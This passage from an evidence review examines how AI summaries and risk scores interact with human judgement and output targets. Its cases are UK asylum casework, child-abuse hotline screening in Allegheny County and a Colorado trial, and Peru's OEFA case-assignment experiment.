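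Open Rights Group calls both 22% and 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The difference is clear for 22%, but with so small a sample, 15% is only just outside the range chance could produce. The two checks also used different standards. In the pilot, a summary could fail for missing information. After the rollout, it failed if a specialist thought it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it a low score for consistency. Specialists also scored relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score could not fail a summary by itself. A specialist might still have called such a summary useless, but the newer standard seems to penalise omissions less, so the summaries could have worsened more since the pilot than the rise in these figures.

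Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth is probably right that this low number reflects the inbox more than the summaries, because writing an email takes time and adds nothing to a caseworker's output. But if around 15% of summaries were bad, caseworkers must have received far more than seven bad ones, and either seldom noticed them or noticed and carried on without reporting them.

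Claimants would be more likely to notice an error in the summary. They can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not give them the summary or tell them that it used AI.

Some of Open Rights Group's claims are stronger than its evidence. It says there is no quality assurance for the summaries, although its own figures come from checks on them. The mandatory monthly check assesses whether caseworkers considered all the evidence, but not the summary itself. The group also says the Home Office uses the tools in every asylum decision. In the borders inspector's survey in the summer of 2025, only 38% of 252 caseworkers had used APS, and 56% had used no AI tool. Use may have grown since, but access to the tools does not show that caseworkers use them.

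Less information is available about APS since its pilot. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it. By August the next minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ended. In July a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED reported the case but did not say whether either tool was involved.

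### What the Home Office and the inspector say

A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions, that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy, and that staff cannot use the tools "in isolation". The department says it regularly monitors them and will publish updated evaluations. It has ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That reason is less convincing because the tool is no longer in a pilot and is available to every caseworker.

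The inspector's 2026 report has only a paragraph on AI. It describes AI use in asylum casework as in its infancy, and the effectiveness and reliability of APS as varied. Inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, which the Home Office does not allow. Managers said they had dealt with those cases. The inspection finished before ACS went live, so the report does not assess the summaries.

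Bot Mutiny reports that by October 2026 the inspector had asked Open Rights Group for more information but would not say whether an inspection of the tools was likely. A new inspection might have to start from scratch. OpenAI says it will retire GPT-4 in January, and accounts differ on whether the Home Office uses that model or the later GPT-4o. If the department has to change models, the failure rate among the 203 summaries will no longer describe the tool in use.

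### Output targets and decision quality

Asylum caseworkers have complained about output targets for years. In the inspectorate's *An inspection of asylum casework August 2020 to May 2021*, they said they had no time to consider the "face behind the case". By 2025 the department had an overall target of reducing undecided claims to below 50,000, which it met that November. Caseworkers also had personal productivity targets, which managers raised in July 2025. The inspector does not give the numbers. In the 2025 survey, 86% of caseworkers disagreed that the targets were at the right level, and only 26% said they regularly met them. Asked what senior managers prioritised, 84% said quantity and 2% said quality.

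The Home Office also has a quality target, that 75% of decisions should receive one of the top two scores out of five. It met this target in some quarters of 2019 and 2020. The share was 45% in the year to March 2024, 51% in the following year and 54% in the year to October 2025, by the inspector's count. The Home Office puts the last figure at 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. Checkers put about 6% or 7% of decisions in the bottom category, which is for decisions that are probably wrong or have a critical error on a matter such as safeguarding.

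These figures do not show that targets alone reduced quality. In 2023 the Home Office quickly hired more than 800 caseworkers without testing whether they could analyse evidence or write decisions. The inspector notes that the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) also linked lower recruitment standards to worse decisions. Training was short, and caseworkers typically left after about 11 months. Quality has improved somewhat since 2023–24, and the higher targets of July 2025 came too late to explain the earlier low scores.

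In 2023 the Home Office limited asylum interviews to two hours, with an optional extra half-hour if a specialist agreed. An internal review in autumn 2024 found that caseworkers were asking claimants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts, and time pressure was the reason given. Between October 2024 and June 2025, almost 18% of completed interviews needed a follow-up interview, compared with 2.1% at the time of the 2021 inspection, when there was no limit. Different staff and procedures may explain part of that rise. The Home Office disputes the inspector's account of the limit and says that since November 2024 it has allowed at least two and a half hours, and up to three where needed.

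ACS works from the transcript, so if the caseworker hurried past the four days in the army camp, even a perfect summary will leave them out. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that UNHCR's observers found many caseworkers lacked the skills to gather detailed and relevant information.

Pressure to finish cases can also favour granting asylum. In 2025 a Home Office team examined 47 grants of asylum and found that 37 had too little evidence behind them and were probably wrong. That share is far above the 6% found in ordinary checks, so the team was presumably looking at cases that already worried it. But the finding shows that caseworkers can accept a weak claim without asking enough questions, as well as reject a sound one.

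No public record shows a target for using ACS or APS, or for saving a set number of minutes with them. APS had reached the last offices by the month managers raised the productivity targets. The inspector mentions both events without connecting them, and a later time-and-motion study supported the new targets. The timing makes it harder to separate the effects of the tool from those of the targets, but it does not show that one led to the other.

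Time savings could still become a target. In a hypothetical 40-hour week, a caseworker who spends eight hours on each case finishes five. If the tools save an hour per case, the caseworker has five hours left, enough to read four full transcripts at 72 minutes each. Managers could instead raise the target to 5.7 cases a week, which would use up all the saved time. A caseworker who doubts a summary and goes back to the transcript would then fall behind, even though the rules require everyone to read it.

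National figures do not yet show a gain in output. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. This isn't good evidence against the tools, because the number of people waiting halved in the year to June, so caseworkers had fewer claims to decide, and the remaining claims may have been harder. Caseworkers were also divided. In the inspector's survey, among those who had used AI tools and had an opinion about them, 40% said AI had helped their productivity and 28% said it had not.

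### A test on the same files

The pilots compared different caseworkers on different cases. A better test would give each file to two caseworkers, one with the summary and one without, and compare their decisions. The Home Office could use closed cases in which the appeal is over, so that no claimant's future would depend on the result. Both caseworkers would work to their usual output target, because summaries may be risky only when caseworkers are short of time. They would probably know it was a test and read more carefully than usual, so the test would tend to underestimate any harm.

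Before the test, experienced caseworkers or lawyers would read every transcript in full and list the material facts, including the claimant's hedges and explanations of apparent contradictions. Caseworkers in the test would receive the tool's summaries unedited, including the bad ones. Someone who did not know which caseworkers had used a summary would then compare each decision with the list.

Suppose caseworkers miss a material fact in 20% of files without the summary and 26% with it. The Home Office would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference if about 800 files were each decided twice, once with the summary and once without. It could also report mixed-evidence files separately, because a lost explanation is most likely to change the outcome in those cases.

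Appeal results would provide a second measure, by showing which group more often reached the tribunal's conclusion. They need careful interpretation because a judge may have heard evidence that was not in the original file. Older appeals are also safer to use than new ones, because a judge's AI summary could omit the same fact as the caseworker's. Immigration judges have had training in using a version of Microsoft Copilot that can summarise cases, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Appeals against refusals include no granted claims, so the test would also need some of those, with the panel judging whether the evidence supported them. Otherwise, a tool that made caseworkers too ready to believe people would score well.

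The test should still record the minutes saved. If the saving held at 23 minutes per file, the Home Office in the example above would save about 38 hours over 100 files, but caseworkers would miss a material fact in six more of those files.

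## Child-abuse hotline screening, where workers often departed from the score

Screeners on a child-abuse hotline decide whether a call should lead to an investigation. The caller may be a teacher worried about a neglected pupil or a parent in the middle of a custody dispute. Callers have often seen only part of what happened and may have reasons to exaggerate it, so the screener has to weigh their account against the family's records. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a blameless family through an investigation.

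In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each reported family from 1 to 20. The county must investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, whatever the score. It can choose whether to investigate the rest, known as general protective service referrals (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

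### What the score predicts

For the first version of the tool, the county trained two models on reports from 2010 to 2014. For each child in a report, one model estimated the risk that the child would be placed outside the home, and the other estimated the risk of another call to the hotline. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and showed the highest score. In its 2024 description of the tool, the county mentions only one prediction, the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.

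The tool works from administrative records, including the family's history with child welfare, the courts and mental health services. According to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), since 2018 the tool has also used the broad type of allegation, such as neglect or conflict between parent and child. It doesn't use the details of what the caller said.

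Those details can matter a lot. In one case that screeners described, the score seemed high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller was worried about a visiting relative, and the tool had no information about the visit. Repeated reports also raise the score, even when two separated parents are reporting each other.

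Removal is an imperfect measure of danger because it depends partly on the agency's actions. One screener pointed out that contact with the agency raises the chance of removal, since only the agency can remove a child. nH Predict had a similar problem because it was trained on stays that depended on what patients could afford. Screeners also have to judge whether a child is safe now, and even an accurate prediction about the next two years may not show that.

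The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the final decision. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, which the supervisor can override by giving written reasons. Investigating a low-scoring family required no such approval in the tool's first years. As with the Home Office's IPIC, disagreeing with the tool could mean extra work, but here only for someone who did not want to investigate a high-scoring family.

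### When the county showed the wrong scores

Some time after the launch, the county found that the tool had been miscalculating scores. Live database queries had sometimes returned zeros where a family had a history, so many scores were too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They checked whether workers' decisions followed the scores they saw or the scores the tool should have shown more closely.

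The sample of 11,802 reports covers the first 17 months of the tool's use and leaves out cases in which workers had no choice. Workers took the tool into account but often overrode it. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the families that would have qualified for a mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such families, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They investigated 66% of the families that the tool labelled mandatory, so they overrode about a third of the labels. Where the label was a mistake, they investigated 57%.

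The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. If workers had followed only the displayed score, the two rates would have been about the same. After investigating, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Kawakami and colleagues report that these caseworkers do not see the score, so their decisions are a partly independent check, though only for families chosen for investigation.

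*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later working paper by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), used a somewhat different sample and adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. It also gives the number of reports with each kind of error.

| | Tool showed the mandatory label | Tool did not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for the label | 891 | 1,958 |
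| Correct score did not call for it | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the families that should have had the label did not get it, while only 41 got it by mistake. The fault therefore mainly tested whether workers would notice a risk that the tool had underestimated. They generally did, investigating families with a missing label at about the same rate as families with a correct one, roughly 77%.

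The 41 mistaken labels are too few to show much about the opposite error. The observed rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate of about 42% to 72%, so the gap between 57% and 66% could be chance. The later analysis suggests that the mistaken labels did some harm. Workers seemed more likely to investigate these families than similar families without a label, and caseworkers seemed less likely to find that the investigation was warranted, though neither result was conclusive. If the pattern is real, automation bias could explain it, or supervisors may not have wanted to justify an override in writing.

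Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from the details of a case whether the fault had made its score wrong, so families with scores that were too low may have been more worrying in other ways. This makes it hard to say how much the workers corrected, although they clearly did not follow the displayed score blindly. A "correct" score in this study is the one the tool would have given with the right data, and it could still be wrong about the child.

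Workers could open the same records that the tool had misread. A screener who saw three earlier reports could tell that a low score looked odd without learning anything new from the caller. Correcting the tool this way is useful, but it is easier than deciding whether to believe a hostile caller when accurate records contradict the caller's account.

Surprisingly, after the launch workers became more likely to investigate the families that should have had the label, even though most of those families never got it. This was perhaps partly because the displayed scores were often still fairly high. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general. If so, a score can affect a decision even when no one follows it, and the Colorado trial described below found some evidence of this.

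### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Before the tool, workers investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports. Afterwards they investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at 9 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

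Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues also found that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities that the tool alone would have produced, as they summarise in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). One worker they interviewed said that someone's time in prison ten years ago had nothing to do with the present situation. A screener can discount an old conviction like that after hearing about the family's life now.

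A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions, because these rates don't show which children were in danger. The 9-point gap also existed before the tool, so whatever caused it was already affecting the workers' decisions. But the comparison does show that a strict target for agreeing with the scores could have widened the gap, up to 15 points if workers had agreed completely.

### The monthly meetings about overrides

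Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline when the tool had been in use for about five years. They watched staff at work and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Several said they felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often, and some admitted they sometimes followed it against their own judgement.

Workers said the county monitored how often staff overrode the mandatory label, which is in effect an agreement rate for the highest-scoring cases. They said an internal analytics team discussed this number at monthly meetings, which some of them had attended and others had only heard about.

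The workers did not know whether the team had an acceptable override rate in mind, but they believed they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said "someone's watching" to make sure that most of these families were investigated, and another worker worried about being accused of not using the tool. Kawakami and colleagues describe no numerical limit and no worker who lost pay or a job over overrides, though the interviews give only the workers' side. The target in Allegheny County may have existed only in the workers' minds, but it still affected some of their decisions. At naviHealth, by contrast, the 1% target appeared in a document listing a coordinator's goals.

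Managers had good reason to look at the number of overrides. If staff override a third of the labels, either the labels are often wrong or staff are ignoring useful warnings. But a monthly count doesn't show which, and it varies a good deal by chance. Fogliato and colleagues' sample has 932 labelled reports over 17 months, or about 55 a month. If workers independently overrode each one with a probability of one-third, they would average 18 overrides a month, but the total would normally range from about 12 to 25. A team could therefore exceed an unspoken limit one month without having changed how it worked. Managers would learn much more by reading the files behind a sample of the overrides.

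The pressure may also have affected cases without the label. One screener the researchers observed had planned to recommend no investigation, but changed the recommendation after seeing a high score. The score was too low to make the investigation mandatory, but the screener said, "I have to recommend it". The same screener had told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be careful with other workers' claims that they ignored the tool.

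Supervisors also faced pressure in the other direction, from caseworkers who complained about having to investigate families for no good reason. Caseworkers do not see the score, so a supervisor who had deferred to it could not easily explain the decision to them. These investigations can also harm other children. The county investigates about as many families as its staff can handle, so a family investigated only because of its label may take the place of one that worried the screener more.

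The designers had hoped that asking for written reasons would make supervisors reconsider before overriding a score and bring in feedback on bad scores. Workers found the task tedious. When they did get a reply, it often explained why the score was right, and some workers stopped giving feedback. The county had told staff little about how the tool worked, for fear that they would manipulate the inputs. Screeners instead made a game of guessing scores, or ran the tool with and without a family member to see how the score changed.

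Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. The faulty scores date from the tool's first 17 months, so the independence workers showed then may not have lasted. Nobody has repeated the test with workers who had heard about their override rate for five years.

### A trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies cannot show whether the tool made children safer. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. That tool used a score from 1 to 20 to predict removal from home within two years. For 17 months from November 2020, the trial randomly assigned each reported household to have its scores shown to workers or hidden from them. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again.

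Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide on new reports. Someone read the caller's account aloud before a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The team then talked until everyone agreed. The workers knew that the tool used only past records and nothing about the present allegation. They could ignore it without professional consequences, and no score made an investigation mandatory. The teams still mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

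Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report. Hospital visits are a better test than removals, which the agency itself decides. Admissions involving an injury fell from about 17 per 100 children to 13, a reduction of 21%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 43% reduction to a 2% increase (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046).

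All six components of the index moved in the same direction, which is encouraging. The most striking result, a 60% fall in the share of children with extremely high index values, came from a comparison the researchers had not planned. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, although the trial was too small to provide much evidence about removals. The tool's lead developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, also helps to run the research programme that included the trial. The trial is good evidence that the tool helped, but a single trial with results this close to the threshold needs repeating.

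Teams investigated about 30% of families whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring families more often. The improvement came from choosing different families on other grounds, not from following the score. When teams could see the score, children in the families they did not investigate came to less harm afterwards, so the teams had apparently missed fewer children in danger. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the score was hidden.

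An agreement rate would not have shown this improvement. Suppose a manager had treated the top 30% of scores as recommendations to investigate, and teams had also investigated 30% of families. If the teams' choices were unrelated to the scores, they would have followed a recommendation to investigate for 9% of all families (0.3 × 0.3) and a recommendation to leave the family alone for 49% (0.7 × 0.7), an agreement rate of 58%. In Colorado, investigation rates barely varied with the score in either group, so the agreement rate would have been close to 58% with or without the tool. The manager would have concluded that staff were ignoring the tool and might have pushed them to follow it more closely.

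### Attention to other information

The teams' notes give some idea of how the score helped. When it was available, notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new" or "prior", which relate the present allegation to the family's past. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave workers a quick summary of the family's history, which left them more attention for what had changed.

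The benefit was almost entirely in complicated cases. The harm index fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and did not fall in the others. Comparing discussions of at least 15 minutes with shorter ones gave similar results. The complicated cases are probably the ones with thin or mixed evidence, which a volume target gives workers most reason to rush.

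The notes are weak evidence at best. Word counts show that the discussions changed a little, but not that the change protected anyone. The score itself may not have mattered much, since a plain reminder to look at the family's history might have worked as well. A trial could test this by including a third group whose teams saw such a reminder but no score.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have made investigations mandatory for the highest scores, as Allegheny County does. When teams worked without the tool, children who scored 20 but whose families the teams did not investigate later experienced almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When teams had the tool, the difference was 0.1. Teams with the tool had apparently already found most of the children whom a mandatory rule would have caught, so the rule would have added many investigations for little benefit.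 This comparison involves few children and is uncertain (p = 0.07).

Seeing the score also seems to have corrected some of the workers' errors. When the score was hidden, teams were far more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. This difference largely disappeared when teams could see the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Neither people nor scores are reliably fairer. In Allegheny County the workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool's, while in Colorado the tool helped to reduce the workers' gap.

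### Why workers kept using their judgement

In both counties, workers had evidence that the tool lacked. Hotline screeners had just heard the caller, whereas Cigna doctors who signed PxDx refusals without seeing the records had no evidence on which to base a disagreement. The division of work was especially clear in Colorado, where the tool summarised the past and the team dealt with the present allegation. Workers who know that the tool has no information about the call have an obvious reason to consider the call themselves. Many Allegheny screeners did not know what went into their score, which made it harder to judge when to rely on it.

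Discussion probably helped as well, though the evidence is weaker. A member of a Colorado team who doubted the score could tell four colleagues, and the team had to decide unanimously. Allegheny County officially assigns one screener and one supervisor to a report, but they work in an open office and often discuss scores that look wrong. Neither study compared groups with people working alone. Grimon and Mills found no clear evidence that larger teams protected children better, although larger teams seemed to treat groups of children more equally on some measures.

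Workers in both places were allowed to disagree, but disagreeing was harder in Allegheny County. Workers there corrected low scores well, which took no special approval, and the only hint of over-reliance involved the label that a supervisor had to override. This fits the idea that workers defer more when overriding is harder. But they may also be more afraid of missing an abused child than of investigating a safe one, which could produce the same pattern. Only an experiment that changed the approval rule alone could separate these explanations.

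Experience may also have mattered, because many of the workers who saw the faulty scores had learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. By the time of the interviews, at least five of the 13 staff had never done their current job without the tool.

Time pressure could weaken all of these protections. One Allegheny screener said they usually followed the score more when rushed. The Colorado teams could spend 15 minutes discussing a difficult report, and the tool seemed to help during those long discussions. A strict target for handling time would have cut those discussions short.

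### The Allegheny tool since 2018

In 2018 the county added the type of allegation to the tool's inputs, as workers had asked, and removed public welfare records. It was still using the tool in May 2024. A county web page, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, also describes the tool as in use and introduces a review of research on its effects, including how these differ from what people believe about them. It is unclear whether the monthly discussions of overrides have continued.

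Similar tools have spread to other counties in Pennsylvania, Colorado and California. Grimon and Mills note, however, that worries about bias have discouraged some states from using them, and Oregon dropped its tool in 2022. In the Colorado trial county, the tool became available for every reported child after the trial ended, so there is no longer a comparison group of families whose scores are hidden.

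## A Peruvian experiment that varied the algorithm and the deadline separately

When a triage tool and a higher target arrive at about the same time, as they did for the Home Office's asylum caseworkers, it is hard to tell which one changed people's work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment that varied an algorithm and a set of deadlines separately at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, in the second half of 2023.

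### How cases reached the analysts

OEFA's legal analysts handle cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. They establish what a company did wrong and propose a fine or other penalty. The agency has nine months from bringing charges to finish a case, or a year with an extension, and must drop any case that takes longer. In 2023 it had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts to help clear it.

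Managers had always shared out the cases as they saw fit, often unevenly. OEFA wanted an algorithm to equalise workloads and make sure that analysts handled the most urgent cases in time. The algorithm sorted cases by industry and urgency, shuffled them and dealt them out evenly among the analysts for that industry. It then selected and scheduled the most valuable set of cases that each analyst had time for, based on the agency's estimates of how long cases of different complexity take. It repeated this for 100 shuffles, and OEFA used the schedule with the most cases due to finish by 31 December.

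Within an industry, then, which analyst got which case was largely a matter of chance. The algorithm had no information about which analysts wrote well or worked reliably under pressure, and OEFA ran it in June, before hiring 34 of them.

The final sample had 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Within each of eight industries, the researchers randomly assigned analysts to receive their cases from managers (39 analysts, 572 cases) or from the algorithm (56 analysts, 833 cases). The algorithm first made case lists for all the analysts. OEFA then erased the lists for the managers' group and had managers share out those cases, so both groups drew on the same pool.

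The algorithm's schedule also suggested completion dates, which analysts did not have to meet. These dates appeared on a random 35% of the cases that managers assigned. In the algorithm's group, 34 analysts saw dates on all their cases and 22 saw them on a random half.

### Fewer cases finished on time

The main outcome was whether an analyst finished a case before 31 December. Algorithmic assignment lowered the chance of this by 5.0 percentage points, or about 42 of the 833 cases in that group. A suggested date raised it by 4.4 points. Ferreira and Cermeño León had expected both to help.

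Both results are uncertain. For the algorithm, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to no effect; for the dates, it runs from roughly no effect to a rise of 9 points. The researchers also randomly reassigned the labels "manager" and "algorithm" among the analysts 1,000 times, and about 7% of these reassignments produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Estimates that don't adjust for case and analyst characteristics are similar but much less precise.

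The completion rate was 44.1% in the managers' group and 37.8% in the algorithm's group. The 40% that the paper gives for the managers' group is the average for the whole sample.

OEFA also cancelled some lists before the trial began: 7 of the 46 in the managers' group, but only 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's. If the cancelled lists would have gone to slower analysts, the managers would look better than they were. The remaining groups were similar in age, experience of the agency and the difficulty of their cases, which makes this bias less likely but does not rule it out.

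### Reading the two-by-two table

Crossing the two treatments produces four groups of cases. The completion rates below are approximate because they combine the overall rate under each method of assignment with the estimated effect of a deadline under that method.

| | No suggested date | Suggested date |
|---|---|---|
| Managers assigned the case | 42.3% (376 cases) | 47.6% (196 cases) |
| The algorithm assigned the case | 37.4% (154 cases) | 37.9% (679 cases) |

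The top left cell is the old way of working. Adding the algorithm alone (moving down) changes the figure by 37.4 − 42.3 = −4.9 points. Adding dates alone (moving right) changes it by 47.6 − 42.3 = +5.3 points. Adding both (moving diagonally) changes it by 37.9 − 42.3 = −4.4 points.

If the two effects added up, introducing both would have raised the rate by 0.4 points, but it fell by 4.4. The difference, −4.8 points, is the interaction, which would mean that dates help less when the algorithm assigns the cases.

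An agency that introduces an algorithm and deadlines in the same month knows the completion rate only with neither change and with both. It cannot work out from those two numbers the effect of each change or how the two interact. In this example, it would see a fall of 4.4 points and might abandon the deadlines, which seem to have helped on their own. The difference would also include the effect of anything else that changed that month, such as the arrival of temporary staff. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* ranks before-and-after comparisons without a comparison group lowest for showing what caused a change.

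Randomisation alone does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the deadlines. A trial that gave half the analysts both and the other half neither would rule out the temporary staff as an explanation, but it would measure only the combined effect. Some analysts have to get one change without the other.

Where that is impossible, the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests methods such as contribution analysis, which gathers evidence from several sources on whether a change worked in the way its designers expected. This can show that a tool probably contributed to a result, but not precisely how much.

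### Did the dates work only under managers?

Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the dates helped only analysts whose managers had assigned their cases. Their estimates suggest this but are too imprecise to establish it. The direct estimate of the interaction is −5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +6, so the dates could have been useless under the algorithm or as effective as they were under managers.

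This matters for the main results too, because the figures of −5.0 and +4.4 come from a model that leaves out the interaction. Leaving it out makes the estimates more precise, and they are correct if the interaction is zero. Otherwise, each figure is a weighted average of a treatment's effect with and without the other treatment. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, found that 19 of 27 experiments of this type in leading economics journals left out the interaction. *(What) Should you do (with) experiments with factorial designs?*, an article on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, warns against dropping the interaction just because it is not statistically significant, since most experiments are too small to detect one.

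OEFA's experiment would have needed roughly nine times as many cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5.5 points. Making the four groups equal in size would have helped somewhat, since the largest had more than four times as many cases as the smallest. Even with equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either treatment's average effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many cases.

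The dates may also have changed which cases analysts finished without changing how many. Suppose an analyst has ten cases with dates and ten without, and has time to finish eight. Without the dates, the analyst would finish four from each group. If the dates lead the analyst to finish five dated cases and three undated ones, the completion rate is 20 percentage points higher for dated cases, but the total is still eight, and putting dates on every case would not increase it.

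The algorithm's group provides some evidence on this, because the researchers randomly chose which analysts saw dates on all their cases and which saw them on half. Analysts with more dates finished a similar share of their cases overall, though the estimate is imprecise. In the managers' group, analysts with a larger share of dated cases finished considerably more, but managers decided who got those cases and may have given them to analysts who would have done well anyway.

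### What the managers knew

Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they knew their staff. A manager may know who drafts well, who understands mining law and who copes with a tight deadline, none of which was in the algorithm's data.

The records show one sign of this. In the managers' group, cases that went to experienced analysts (those with more than the median five years of legal analysis) were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than cases that went to others. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points. The algorithm also seems to have reduced timely completion mainly for complex cases. The reduction was less than 1 point for simple cases and about 9 points larger for complex ones, although this result is only marginally significant and weakens in another version of the analysis.

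The explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence fits it poorly. About 60% of the analysts had joined since January, so managers cannot have known most of them for long. Experienced analysts were also no more likely than others to finish a case on time, after allowing for complexity. Matching could still have helped if experience matters mainly in complex cases. Comparing experienced and inexperienced analysts on those cases alone would test this.

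The personnel files also list years of experience. If the managers' main advantage was matching complex cases to experienced staff, OEFA might recover much of the loss by adding experience to the algorithm. Only the managers' less tangible knowledge, such as who writes clearly, would be hard to replace, and the experiment did not measure that.

*Asignación automatizada y productividad de funcionarios públicos* (2026), a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which worked with OEFA on the trial, offers another explanation, that analysts may have given lower priority to cases that did not come from their own manager. Something similar may have happened in a Senegalese experiment in which tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and an algorithm chose the rest. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less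 likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion, which suggests that the inspectors' choices were better.

Managers in the experiment also had fewer people to assign cases to than usual, because the algorithm assigned cases to the rest of the staff. They may have made each assignment more carefully than they could have for the whole staff, in which case their advantage in the experiment was larger than it would normally be.

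Officials do not always know more than an algorithm. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, a study of property tax in Senegal, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) attribute gaps in performance to officials' limited knowledge and consider algorithms a promising way to expand the tax base. OEFA's algorithm was also easy to outperform because it assigned cases partly by lottery.

### Timeliness and the quality of decisions

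The experiment's main outcome, closure by 31 December, is itself the kind of target that can distort decisions. OEFA wanted the cases closed by that date and chose the shuffle that was expected to close the most, but it did worse on this measure than managers who used their own judgement. The date mattered more to the agency than it did legally, since only 15% of the cases had a limitation period that ended before the new year. For most of the others, finishing in January instead of December may have done little harm.

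Because a closed case may have been decided badly, Ferreira and Cermeño León also checked penalties, fines and appeals. They found no clear effect of either the algorithm or the suggested dates. Companies appealed in about 31% of the cases with appeals data, and the algorithm's estimated effect on that rate was close to zero, give or take 6 percentage points. The estimates for fines are much less precise. Fines were about a third higher in cases with suggested dates, but the true effect could be anywhere from a small reduction to an increase of almost 90%.

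Penalties and fines were known only for cases that analysts had finished, and the treatments affected which cases they finished. For instance, if deadlines led analysts to finish more of the easy cases, average quality could look steady even if they were reading each file less carefully. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the appeals results as evidence against a large decline in quality, but elsewhere in the paper they make the stronger claim that neither treatment affected quality.

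Appeals also don't reveal violations that analysts overlooked, because a company has no reason to appeal when the agency drops its case. Analysts recorded about 0.6 more violations in cases with dates, on an average of 3.4, which might mean that they worked more thoroughly. But the researchers tested many outcomes, so this difference could easily be chance.

The researchers had planned to measure quality more directly by counting corrections to analysts' work, but they could not get the data. Auditing a sample of files from all four groups, including cases that ended without a penalty, would have been an even better measure.

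### From case lists to recommendations

OEFA's algorithm assigned cases to analysts but gave them no recommendation to accept or override, so the experiment provides no evidence about automation bias or agreement targets. The results are more relevant to how organisations distribute difficult cases. A hospital or welfare office that distributes cases evenly might also send the hardest ones to people less able to handle them.

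The suggested dates were also much weaker than most of the targets in earlier sections, because analysts faced no penalty for missing them. Former naviHealth coordinators, by contrast, said they risked discipline for missing their targets. A date without a penalty may help people plan their work while leaving them free to spend longer on a difficult file. OEFA also wanted every case closed by the end of the year, whether or not it had a suggested date, so the experiment had no comparison group without a target.

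Innovations for Poverty Action recommends that OEFA use suggested dates more widely and let managers adjust lists drafted by an algorithm. Using more dates is reasonable because they are cheap and showed no obvious harm. The experiment did not test having managers adjust an algorithm's lists. This might keep workloads even while still using the managers' knowledge, or busy managers might approve the drafts without reading them.

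The same design could separate the effect of a recommendation tool from that of a real performance target. An organisation could randomise case by case whether reviewers see a score, as the bail trial in the next section did, but it would have to randomise the target by reviewer or by team. A reviewer with a time limit on only half of their files could take the extra minutes from the other half, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the limit.

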